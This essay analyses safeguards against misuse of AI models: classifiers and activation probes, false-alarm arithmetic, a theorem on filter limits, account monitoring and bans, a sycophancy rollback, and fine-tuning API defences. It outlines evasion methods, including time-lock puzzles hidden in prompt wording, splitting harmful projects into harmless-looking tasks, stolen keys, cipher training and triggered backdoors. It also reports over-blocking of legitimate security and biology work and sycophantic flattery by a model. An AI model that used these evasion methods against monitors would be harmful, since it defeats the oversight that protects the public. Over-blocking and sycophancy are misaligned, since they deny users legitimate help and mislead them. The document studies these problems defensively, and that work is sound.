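Cybersecurity is a harder subject for a filter than nerve agents, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes Google developed to filter cybersecurity requests. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, some close to a million tokens, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. A redesigned probe that scores the prompt by its most suspicious short passage missed 3%.

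The redesigned probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to look innocent. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Like Anthropic, they recommend a cascade. When the probe passed its uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

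Reflection AI's probe is newer and does better on long agent sessions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled stretches of such sessions (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Because each stretch has its own label, instead of one label covering the whole session, the probe learns which parts are harmful. It can then flag a harmful request and still let a harmless reply through. The probe also keeps a running memory of the session, so each score reflects what came before.

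The probe caught 93.1% of harmful stretches in sessions kept back for testing. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text instead of the activations, caught 72.7% at the matching setting. The probe also flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in that test, which had been picked to be difficult. That rate would be far too high in an ordinary service, but the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Text-reading models still did better on short, isolated requests when false alarms had to be rare.

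Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teamer had made against their model, Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.56% that succeeded without being flagged when the probe was in place. For 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, the probe missed at least one successful attack. The red-teamer had no chance to adapt to the probe, so these figures probably overstate how well it would work against an attacker who could.

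The probe slowed Beam slightly. On a separate processor, it reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 users connected. When it shared the model's processors, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

### What filters add to refusal training

Sharma and colleagues compared filters with refusal training by running a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against four set-ups. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. That rate was low because red-teamers had often altered their questions so much that even a compliant answer was no longer harmful. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier to 0.5%.

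The two classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that had got past refusal training, partly because an attacker now has to get the same prompt past several systems. The changes to the prompt that this requires can also make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had beaten the older filters to a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

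The comparison is a little unfair to refusal training. People wrote those prompts to get past a trained model, so the prompts are drawn from the ones that refusal training handles worst. Refusal training still turns away people who simply ask. The classifiers were always used on top of it, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do alone. They also cover only subjects that someone has written rules for. But for a well-defined danger on a closed API, a vendor that relied on refusals alone would be going without the safeguard that did most of the blocking in this test.

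### Five thousand false alarms a day

Suppose that a service handles ten million exchanges a day and that ten of them are harmful. Its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. These are close to Anthropic's published figures, though the first comes from the 2025 system and the second from the 2026 one. (The 0.05% is strictly the share of all traffic refused, but when almost all traffic is harmless the two are practically the same.)

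The filter catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful exchanges a day. It also flags 9,999,990 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

9.5 / (9.5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.19%

or about one in 530. A better detection rate hardly helps, since even a filter that caught all ten would be right only 0.2% of the time. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, some 500 times lower than it is. The result depends heavily on how common harm is, which nobody knows with any precision. With a thousand harmful exchanges a day instead of ten, about 16% of the flags would be correct.

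Withholding a flagged reply is still worthwhile if letting a harmful exchange through is more than about 530 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is clearly the case for instructions for a nerve agent, but not for a rude poem. A single flag is very weak evidence against a customer, however, so a vendor that closed accounts after one flag would nearly always be punishing an innocent customer. Human review is possible but expensive. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags a day would take more than 400 hours to review, the daily work of about fifty people.

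Because attacks are so rare, Kramár and colleagues at Google counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set their probe's threshold. The probe they chose still flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms in ten million exchanges if the vendor acted on the probe alone.

The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. The same probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless requests about cybersecurity, nearly ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues accepted this deliberately and gave such errors much less weight. This is reasonable for a service whose users mostly want help with other things, but the false alarms fall mainly on people who work in cybersecurity, the field the filter is meant to protect.

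### The people who get blocked

In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in that OpenAI (2026) later linked to its own models under evaluation. The team wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading models on commercial APIs. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face didn't say whether filters or the models' own refusals were responsible.

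The team turned to Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. The model helped reconstruct the attack in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag their accounts during an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models. Others with a political interest quickly took up the story, including David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who cited it as proof that limits on American models only make the country less competitive.

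Hugging Face drew the narrower conclusion that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an incident. That seems right. The logs were full of attack commands because the team was studying an attack, and no classifier could have determined from the text alone that the senders were the victims. The block's effect was also limited, since anyone could download a model that was good enough to do the work.

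Anthropic accepted many more wrong blocks when it released Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company didn't yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months for everybody, including the many users with no interest in biology.

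The system sent blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of returning an error message. This makes a false alarm much less harmful, because somebody asking about a blood test would get a somewhat worse answer rather than none. A blocked attacker still lost access to the abilities that worried Anthropic.

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for their research. To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic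 cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company says it wants to give professional biologists access by checking who they are.

The 85% figure measures only how much less often the classifier intervenes. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no detection rate for either version. Without those rates, an outsider can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient threshold.

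### A theorem about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that there is a limit to how far filters can be improved with more data and work. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there can be a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

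The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are sealed messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise, as Ball and colleagues point out, the vendor could use the filter in place of the model, and would have to worry about the filter's own safety.
- The filter can't see inside the model. Its makers may have sent the model any prompts they liked while training the filter.
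- The filter has to let harmless prompts through nearly all the time, which rules out blocking everything.

In the best-known time-lock puzzle, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and locks the message with a key derived from

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Someone who knows only *n* and *r* has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker knows the two primes and can use them to work out the key almost at once.

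The proof hides such a puzzle in the wording of a prompt. Prompts from any varied source involve many arbitrary word choices. Ball and colleagues show how to use those choices to encode the puzzle and an encrypted request, so that the result looks like any other prompt from the same source. Their model recovers the puzzle from the words, takes the *t* steps needed to solve it, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that can't run for *t* steps can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

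Ball and colleagues designed the model for this proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for building prompt filters that would work on every possible model, but it doesn't show that prompt filters fail on the models people use. Ball and colleagues respond that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking flaws become real ones. In 2016, thieves used one to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. This history is a good reason to look for such flaws, but it isn't evidence that today's models have this one.

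The theorem is also limited in practice because vendors check more than prompts. In its construction, the hidden request produces an ordinary harmful reply, which an output classifier can catch however innocent the prompt looked. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem about output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies where nobody can efficiently tell from a reply whether it is harmful. Their example is a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of customers. They accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Weapons instructions are usually easier to recognise as harmful, since a novice has to be able to follow them. However, a model can be made to disguise its replies, which is partly why the exchange classifier exists.

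The theorem doesn't cover probes, because they use the model's activations, the intermediate results of its computation. Reflection AI's probe has only about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than the model it guards. But if the model has to decode a request before it can obey, some trace of the decoded request should appear in the activations, and the probe may detect it without doing the decoding itself. The probe could still miss it, because it was trained on ordinary harmful requests and a decoded one may look different.

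Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and that filters outside the model can't make it safe. Their proofs don't fully support this conclusion for a vendor filtering misuse of a model it trained itself. Two additional theorems support it better. They cover models that cooperate with an attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by using a published one. In these cases, no prompt filter works, even if it can use far more computing than the model. These theorems matter for a company that puts a filter in front of weights from a source it doesn't trust, because whoever trained the model could have planted such a key.

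## Watching accounts, banning users and withdrawing a model

A filter checks one exchange at a time, and because harmful exchanges are so rare, almost all of its flags are false alarms. Over days or weeks, a vendor can link requests across sessions and accounts, check who is sending them, investigate, ban the people responsible and warn other companies. When the problem is in the model itself, the vendor can patch it or take it offline.

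### From single flags to patterns

Suppose that a million harmless accounts each send 100 requests a week and that the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them. That makes 50,000 false flags, far too many to investigate. But each account gets only 0.05 false flags on average, so if they fall at random, the chance of one account getting three or more is about

0.05³ / 6 ≈ 0.00002

or one in 50,000. Only about 20 harmless accounts would reach three flags in a week, few enough for people to review. Somebody who asked for help with ten harmful steps would reach three about 95% of the time, even if the filter caught only half of the requests.

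False flags go mostly to people such as virologists and security engineers, who might collect three a week just by doing their jobs. An attacker can spread ten requests over ten accounts so that each gets at most one flag. Investigators therefore look for what accounts have in common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. The operator's program repeatedly requested batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to open new accounts, so it has since built detectors for their habits.

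### Checking who is asking

A ban does little to a user who can open a new account in five minutes. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts whose users don't provide it. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for a banned user to return. One criminal operation described in Anthropic's report captured the sessions of people who had just passed a genuine identity check at an online service.

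A stricter approach is to offer the strongest abilities only to customers the vendor has approved. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, through an invitation-only programme that about 200 firms had joined. A vendor can learn far more about each of 200 firms than it can infer about a user from the wording of a request.

Approval also makes those firms attractive targets. The same criminal operation stole working access keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, from a company that builds on AI models. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

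### Anthropic's September 2026 report

The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't a typical sample.

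One of the biology investigations began when a filter blocked a request. Anthropic's own detectors or investigators found most of the other cases, but outsiders supplied the lead for two of the nine influence operations. OpenAI passed on a tip about an operator in Kenya, and All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

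Some operations lasted weeks. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen access keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. A Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps had Claude write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and at least 25,000 people talked to its invented characters. The report gives these durations but seldom says how much time passed between the first harmful request and its discovery, which would show how well the monitoring works.

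The report also cannot show how much misuse Anthropic missed. Comparing two independent searches is one way to estimate that. For example, if Anthropic found 40 operations, outside investigators found ten, and five were on both lists, Anthropic would have found half of the outsiders' cases, which suggests about 80 operations in all. The report doesn't give this overlap, and the estimate would probably be too low anyway, since people who hide well from one investigator tend to hide well from others.

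Anthropic says it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months and never had access to Mythos. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and was offline for most of the rest of that month, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

### Five biology cases

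Anthropic investigated five cases in which researchers' work could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and it still couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate or hostile.

| Research | Possible peaceful use | What worried Anthropic | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | The plan named a military research institute | Blocked the grant-writing requests |
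| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain | The result could be a pandemic virus | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Finding the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Weakening a virus | The same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen one | Let it through |
| Cataloguing venom toxins and optimising new ones | Painkillers and antidepressants | The catalogue also covered paralysing toxins | Let most of it through |
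| Redesigning toxins by computer | Therapies | The researcher kept the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Let most of it through |

Anthropic doesn't allege that any of these researchers meant harm. An experiment on which mutations help a virus spread may be much the same whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon, so reading more of the transcript may not show which goal a researcher has. Even a researcher's honest explanation of the work can be wrong. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

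The circumstantial evidence is ambiguous too. In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and Anthropic treats some of this concealment as a warning sign. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in those countries, so a scientist there would have to hide their location to use it for anything. The link to a military institute is more troubling, although armies also fund vaccine research. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists, so outsiders can't check its reading of the evidence.

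Anthropic could ban these accounts without deciding what the research was for, because using Claude from those places broke its rules. If the same requests had come from a university in a country it serves, it would have had to judge the purpose of the research. Banning everyone at a suspect institution would be crude. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

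Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. This is probably the best option, since a vendor can ask a laboratory about its funding, safety rules and staff, but it isn't a complete answer. Many Biopreparat scientists would have passed a check on their intentions because they didn't know what their work was for.

### Ways around account monitoring

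Splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces can get it past both filters and refusals. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator seeking help with malware, but the safeguards did worse when the operator presented the work as a series of small web-development jobs. A cell in Yemen that was developing guided rockets split its programming across many sessions so that none revealed the whole plan. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer of military goods as especially hard to detect because requests for price quotes and supplier lists are so ordinary.

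Account monitoring is supposed to catch such projects, and in these cases Anthropic did eventually find them. Detection is harder when each vendor sees only part of the operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for its invented characters, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for the pictures. No single conversation revealed the fraud. The vendors could understand the whole operation only by combining what they knew, which is one reason Anthropic shared its findings with them.

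An account may also be used by many people, or by someone other than its owner. One of the biology cases involved a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. When an attacker uses stolen keys, the requests arrive under the legitimate owner's name and mix with the owner's own traffic. Vetting customers doesn't help much here, because the vendor's checks cover the owner rather than the attacker.

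Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the vendor keeps no record of their prompts and replies. They may have good reasons for this, such as protecting medical records. But if a tip comes in three weeks later, investigators have no transcripts to read, and they can't search old traffic for a newly discovered pattern.

The chikungunya case combined several of these problems. The researchers normally used a platform that served dozens of life scientists, hid their location and sent their requests through a service with zero data retention. The platform's developers did their own programming through other accounts, outside that service, which probably gave Anthropic more to investigate. They also built a system to redirect to a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse.

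In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using new consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the platform's users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

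### Harm before the ban

Bans work best against operations that need time to become harmful. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real readers had responded to the articles when Anthropic removed the agency's account. A vendor has an advantage over a social media company because it may notice a propaganda campaign while its operators are still producing the material.

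Hackers can finish much sooner. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The activist who attacked European parties got into at least 14 organisations and copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform. Closing the activist's access doesn't recover those records.

A ban also does little to stop people using software they have already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, meant to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude, but the platform runs on local computers with a local model. The cell in Yemen had also built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

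### Taking back an update

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a vendor can act when the fault is in the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data showed that the model was too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

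Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly without retraining. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty model for around five days.

OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it went ahead. User approval was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI suspects that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the problem.

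This case suited withdrawal because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, where many people could notice it, and OpenAI had a working older version to restore. By contrast, someone secretly misusing a model won't send feedback about it. Even replacing the model for everyone couldn't undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

Bringing a model back can take longer than removing it. The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and access returned in stages. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, after the government approved this on June 26. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 on its own service, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer.

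### Holding back the next model

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay on slowing AI development by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which he wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

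Some coverage confused the hold on general release with another decision in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The hold on general release concerned misuse, and lifting it depends on better classifiers rather than a date. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

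The hold is good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its safeguards. The company could already investigate accounts, demand identification, ban users and withdraw a model, and it presumably judged that these measures wouldn't make up for the filters' weaknesses. The passage gives neither the detection rate that Anthropic requires nor the rate that its filters achieved, which makes the evidence less useful. Amodei calls such delays costly, and a postponed launch does lose sales, though Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

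A company's own employees can still use a model that it keeps from the public. Johnson reports that Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

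## Letting customers fine-tune through an API

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the vendor's test results no longer describe the model in use, though the vendor still holds the weights and serves every request.

When customers fine-tune a model through an API, a careful vendor has five chances to catch a problem. It can vet the customer, screen the training data, limit or correct the training, test the tuned model, and monitor how people use it.

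### How little training it takes

*The Open-Weight Paradox* takes its figure of ten examples and $0.20 from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service. The model then gave harmful answers to 88.8% of 330 harmful requests, up from 1.8% before the training. In a separate comparison, training it on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning improves the model at the customer's task, but nothing in the process preserves its refusals.

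Requiring larger training files wouldn't solve this, because an attacker could pad a hostile file with harmless examples. The requirement would also affect honest customers, who use small files too, since OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the requests explained that it was for a security class. Another version of the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so it would have passed a test that didn't include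 the trigger.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training on bad advice in other fields, then reversed it by training on a few hundred harmless examples. A customer who fine-tunes on carelessly collected data could therefore damage a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the data, but a vendor that notices may be able to repair it with little additional training.

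### Checking the customer and the data

Fine-tuning customers are easier to vet than chat users because there are fewer of them. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through their tuned versions of the two models. A vendor can ask a few hundred firms what they are building and turn away those with no plausible purpose, but this doesn't prevent an honest customer's data from accidentally weakening the model's refusals.

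The next step is to screen the training file. The automatic check described in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. This kind of check catches openly harmful examples, including ones that a customer left in by accident. It would probably miss a file of insecure code, which fits none of the four categories.

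Screening that judges one example at a time has repeatedly missed hostile training sets in which every example looks harmless. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's moderation model over eight hostile training sets from earlier research, and it flagged nothing in most of them. In one set, where 1% of the examples were hostile, it flagged some of the harmless examples, including a passage about the fear of death, and none of the hostile ones. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, found that other guardrail models have a similar weakness.

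Screening also blocks honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation that needed violent examples to train a classifier, but Microsoft's check rejected the file because it contained them. The organisation already had permission to adjust the filters on models it deployed, but customers can't change Microsoft's separate limits on training data. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe although OpenAI's public moderation model flagged nothing in it. A vendor has a reason to keep its exact criteria secret, since attackers would use them too, but honest customers then have to guess what to fix.

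### Changing how the model trains

Because the vendor runs the training, it can add examples of refusals, freeze some of the weights, or give suspicious examples less influence. It can also repair the model afterwards. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Antidote, which finds and removes the parameters most responsible for harmful behaviour, with little loss of usefulness.

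These methods are better suited to accidents than to attacks. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examined a defence in which the provider freezes part of the model during a customer's training. The defence helped when a little harmful data had got into an ordinary training set, but not against an attacker who controls how much of the data is harmful.

The evidence is mixed even for defenses against accidents. *TamperBench* tested RSN-Tune, a method meant to stop harmless training from weakening refusals, and found no evidence that it helped, even when using the inventors' own code. *TamperBench* also reproduced a good result for T-Vaccine, which strengthens a model before customers train it. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, a small Llama 2 model protected with T-Vaccine had a harmfulness rate of 7% and reached 91.2% accuracy on the customer's task.

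Stronger protection can also make the service worse. *Antibody* (2026) notes that many existing defences either protect too little or reduce the model's performance on the customer's task. Its own method reduces the influence of harmful examples during training. An and colleagues adjust the influence of individual tokens, so that the rest of a useful example can still be used when one passage is harmful. Both methods reduce the damage, but somebody still has to examine the result to find out whether a customer is hostile.

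### Auditing the tuned model

Microsoft tests each fine-tuned model in a simulated conversation, which catches models that have become generally willing to help with harmful requests. However, Egler and colleagues found that several hostile models looked fairly safe when asked harmful questions directly, because they behaved harmfully only when asked in the way they had been trained to recognise.

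They therefore built an auditor that uses the training data to decide what to test. This AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools, could read the data, question the original and tuned models side by side, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt that test to whatever the data seemed to teach. In one audit, it worked out a code from three training examples and asked both models a harmful question in that code. The original model couldn't interpret the question, while the tuned one gave a harmful answer. The auditor ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

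Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight hostile and five harmless models, which they had trained through OpenAI's own service. Each set-up audited every model 20 times, making 160 audits of hostile models and 100 of harmless ones. The table gives the share of hostile-model audits that the auditor flagged with the threshold set to allow a given false positive rate.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
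|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
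| Data and questions, with ten audits reviewed by an eleventh | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The best-known figure, 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, is fragile because 1% of 100 harmless audits is one false alarm, so a single odd score can move the threshold a long way. That probably explains why the ability to run code seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% in the middle column but makes almost no difference in the last one. The figure is also the best of nine single-auditor set-ups, and Egler and colleagues measured it on the same 13 models they used to compare them, so detection of new attacks will probably be somewhat lower. The set-up with the adapted test looks steadier, since it caught 45.3% with no false alarms.

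With all its tools, the auditor caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model, which contain no visible hint of harm. When it flagged that model, it often did so because it mistook a harmless instruction in the prompts for a jailbreak. It also struggled when hostile examples were rare. If 1% of the examples in a file are hostile, an auditor that reads 20 at random has an 82% chance of seeing no hostile ones. Summarising the whole file solved that problem.

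Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. The auditor also gave high scores to a model trained on protein data, because it judged that the data contained false medical information. Biologists and speakers of less common languages might therefore face more delays than other customers. A strong enough auditor can also jailbreak an ordinary model and wrongly attribute the failure to the customer's training, so it has to check whether the original model fails in the same way.

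These findings come from the AI models of 2025. A newer auditor would probably do better, but attackers have newer models too. Egler and colleagues also warn that a customer could plant text in the training data to mislead the auditor, though their own attempts to distract it failed. A vendor's safeguards can also hinder auditing. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet because the more capable Opus 4 refused to work with material on weapons or explicit codes.

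### Ten thousand jobs a month

Suppose that customers submit 10,000 tuning jobs a month, five of them hostile, and that the vendor audits every job with the 56.2% set-up. The auditor would correctly flag

5 × 0.562 ≈ 2.8 hostile jobs

and wrongly flag

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 harmless ones.

Only about 2.7% of flagged customers (2.8 / 102.8) are hostile. About two hostile models a month would get through, or 26 a year.

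These numbers are still much better than those for a filter on a chat service, because customers submit fewer tuning jobs than chat requests. The filter in the earlier example raised 5,000 false alarms a day, too many for people to investigate. Screening tuning jobs raises about 100 a month. If each takes two hours to review, the total is roughly 200 hours a month, or little more than one full-time reviewer. Honest customers get their model after a day or two.

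But the 1% comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7%. That would mean 470 false alarms a month. Even that range is optimistic, because the 100 audits covered only five harmless models and real customers' projects vary far more. A vendor could measure the rate by auditing a few thousand of its existing customers' models before it blocks anyone.

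The version in which an eleventh auditor reviews ten audits would catch about 2.5 of the five hostile jobs. It raised no false alarms in 100 test audits, but that is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3%, or 300 a month. Egler and colleagues put a simple audit at about $1 and their average tuning job at $120. Auditing every job once would cost the vendor about $10,000 a month, against $1.2 million in fees, and the eleven-audit version would cost at least ten times as much. Using it only on jobs that a single audit finds suspicious would be cheaper, but would miss whatever the first audit missed.

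The calculation also treats the five hostile jobs as separate events, but a rejected attacker may try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, an attacker who tried three times would get at least one model through 82% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who has found a method the auditor handles badly will do better than this. The auditor is therefore much more useful if the vendor vets customers, so that someone who has been caught can't return under another name.

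A vendor can also repeat the audits, because it still holds the weights of every model its customers tuned. If researchers publish a new attack in March, the vendor can check the models tuned in January and withdraw any that fail.

### Monitoring a model that a customer has trained

Some hostile models will get through, so the vendor has to monitor what they do, even when a customer has trained one to answer in a form the usual filters can't read.

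Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built a benchmark called CIFR for one version of this problem, in which a customer trains the model to handle harmful requests in code. They made seven hostile versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, each with its own code, and many harmless versions. Then they compared four ways of spotting harmful requests:

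- OpenAI's moderation model caught almost nothing, at best 0.2% of the requests in any code.
- A leading general-purpose model, with instructions to watch for codes, caught every request in five of the codes but only 80.7% and 45.8% in the other two.
- The tuned model, checking its own inputs, caught between 87.4% and 99.9%.
- A probe on the tuned model's activations caught between 96.8% and 100%, with an average above 99%.

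The self-check did surprisingly well, but a vendor can't rely on it because the attacker trained the model doing the checking and could have taught it to approve everything.

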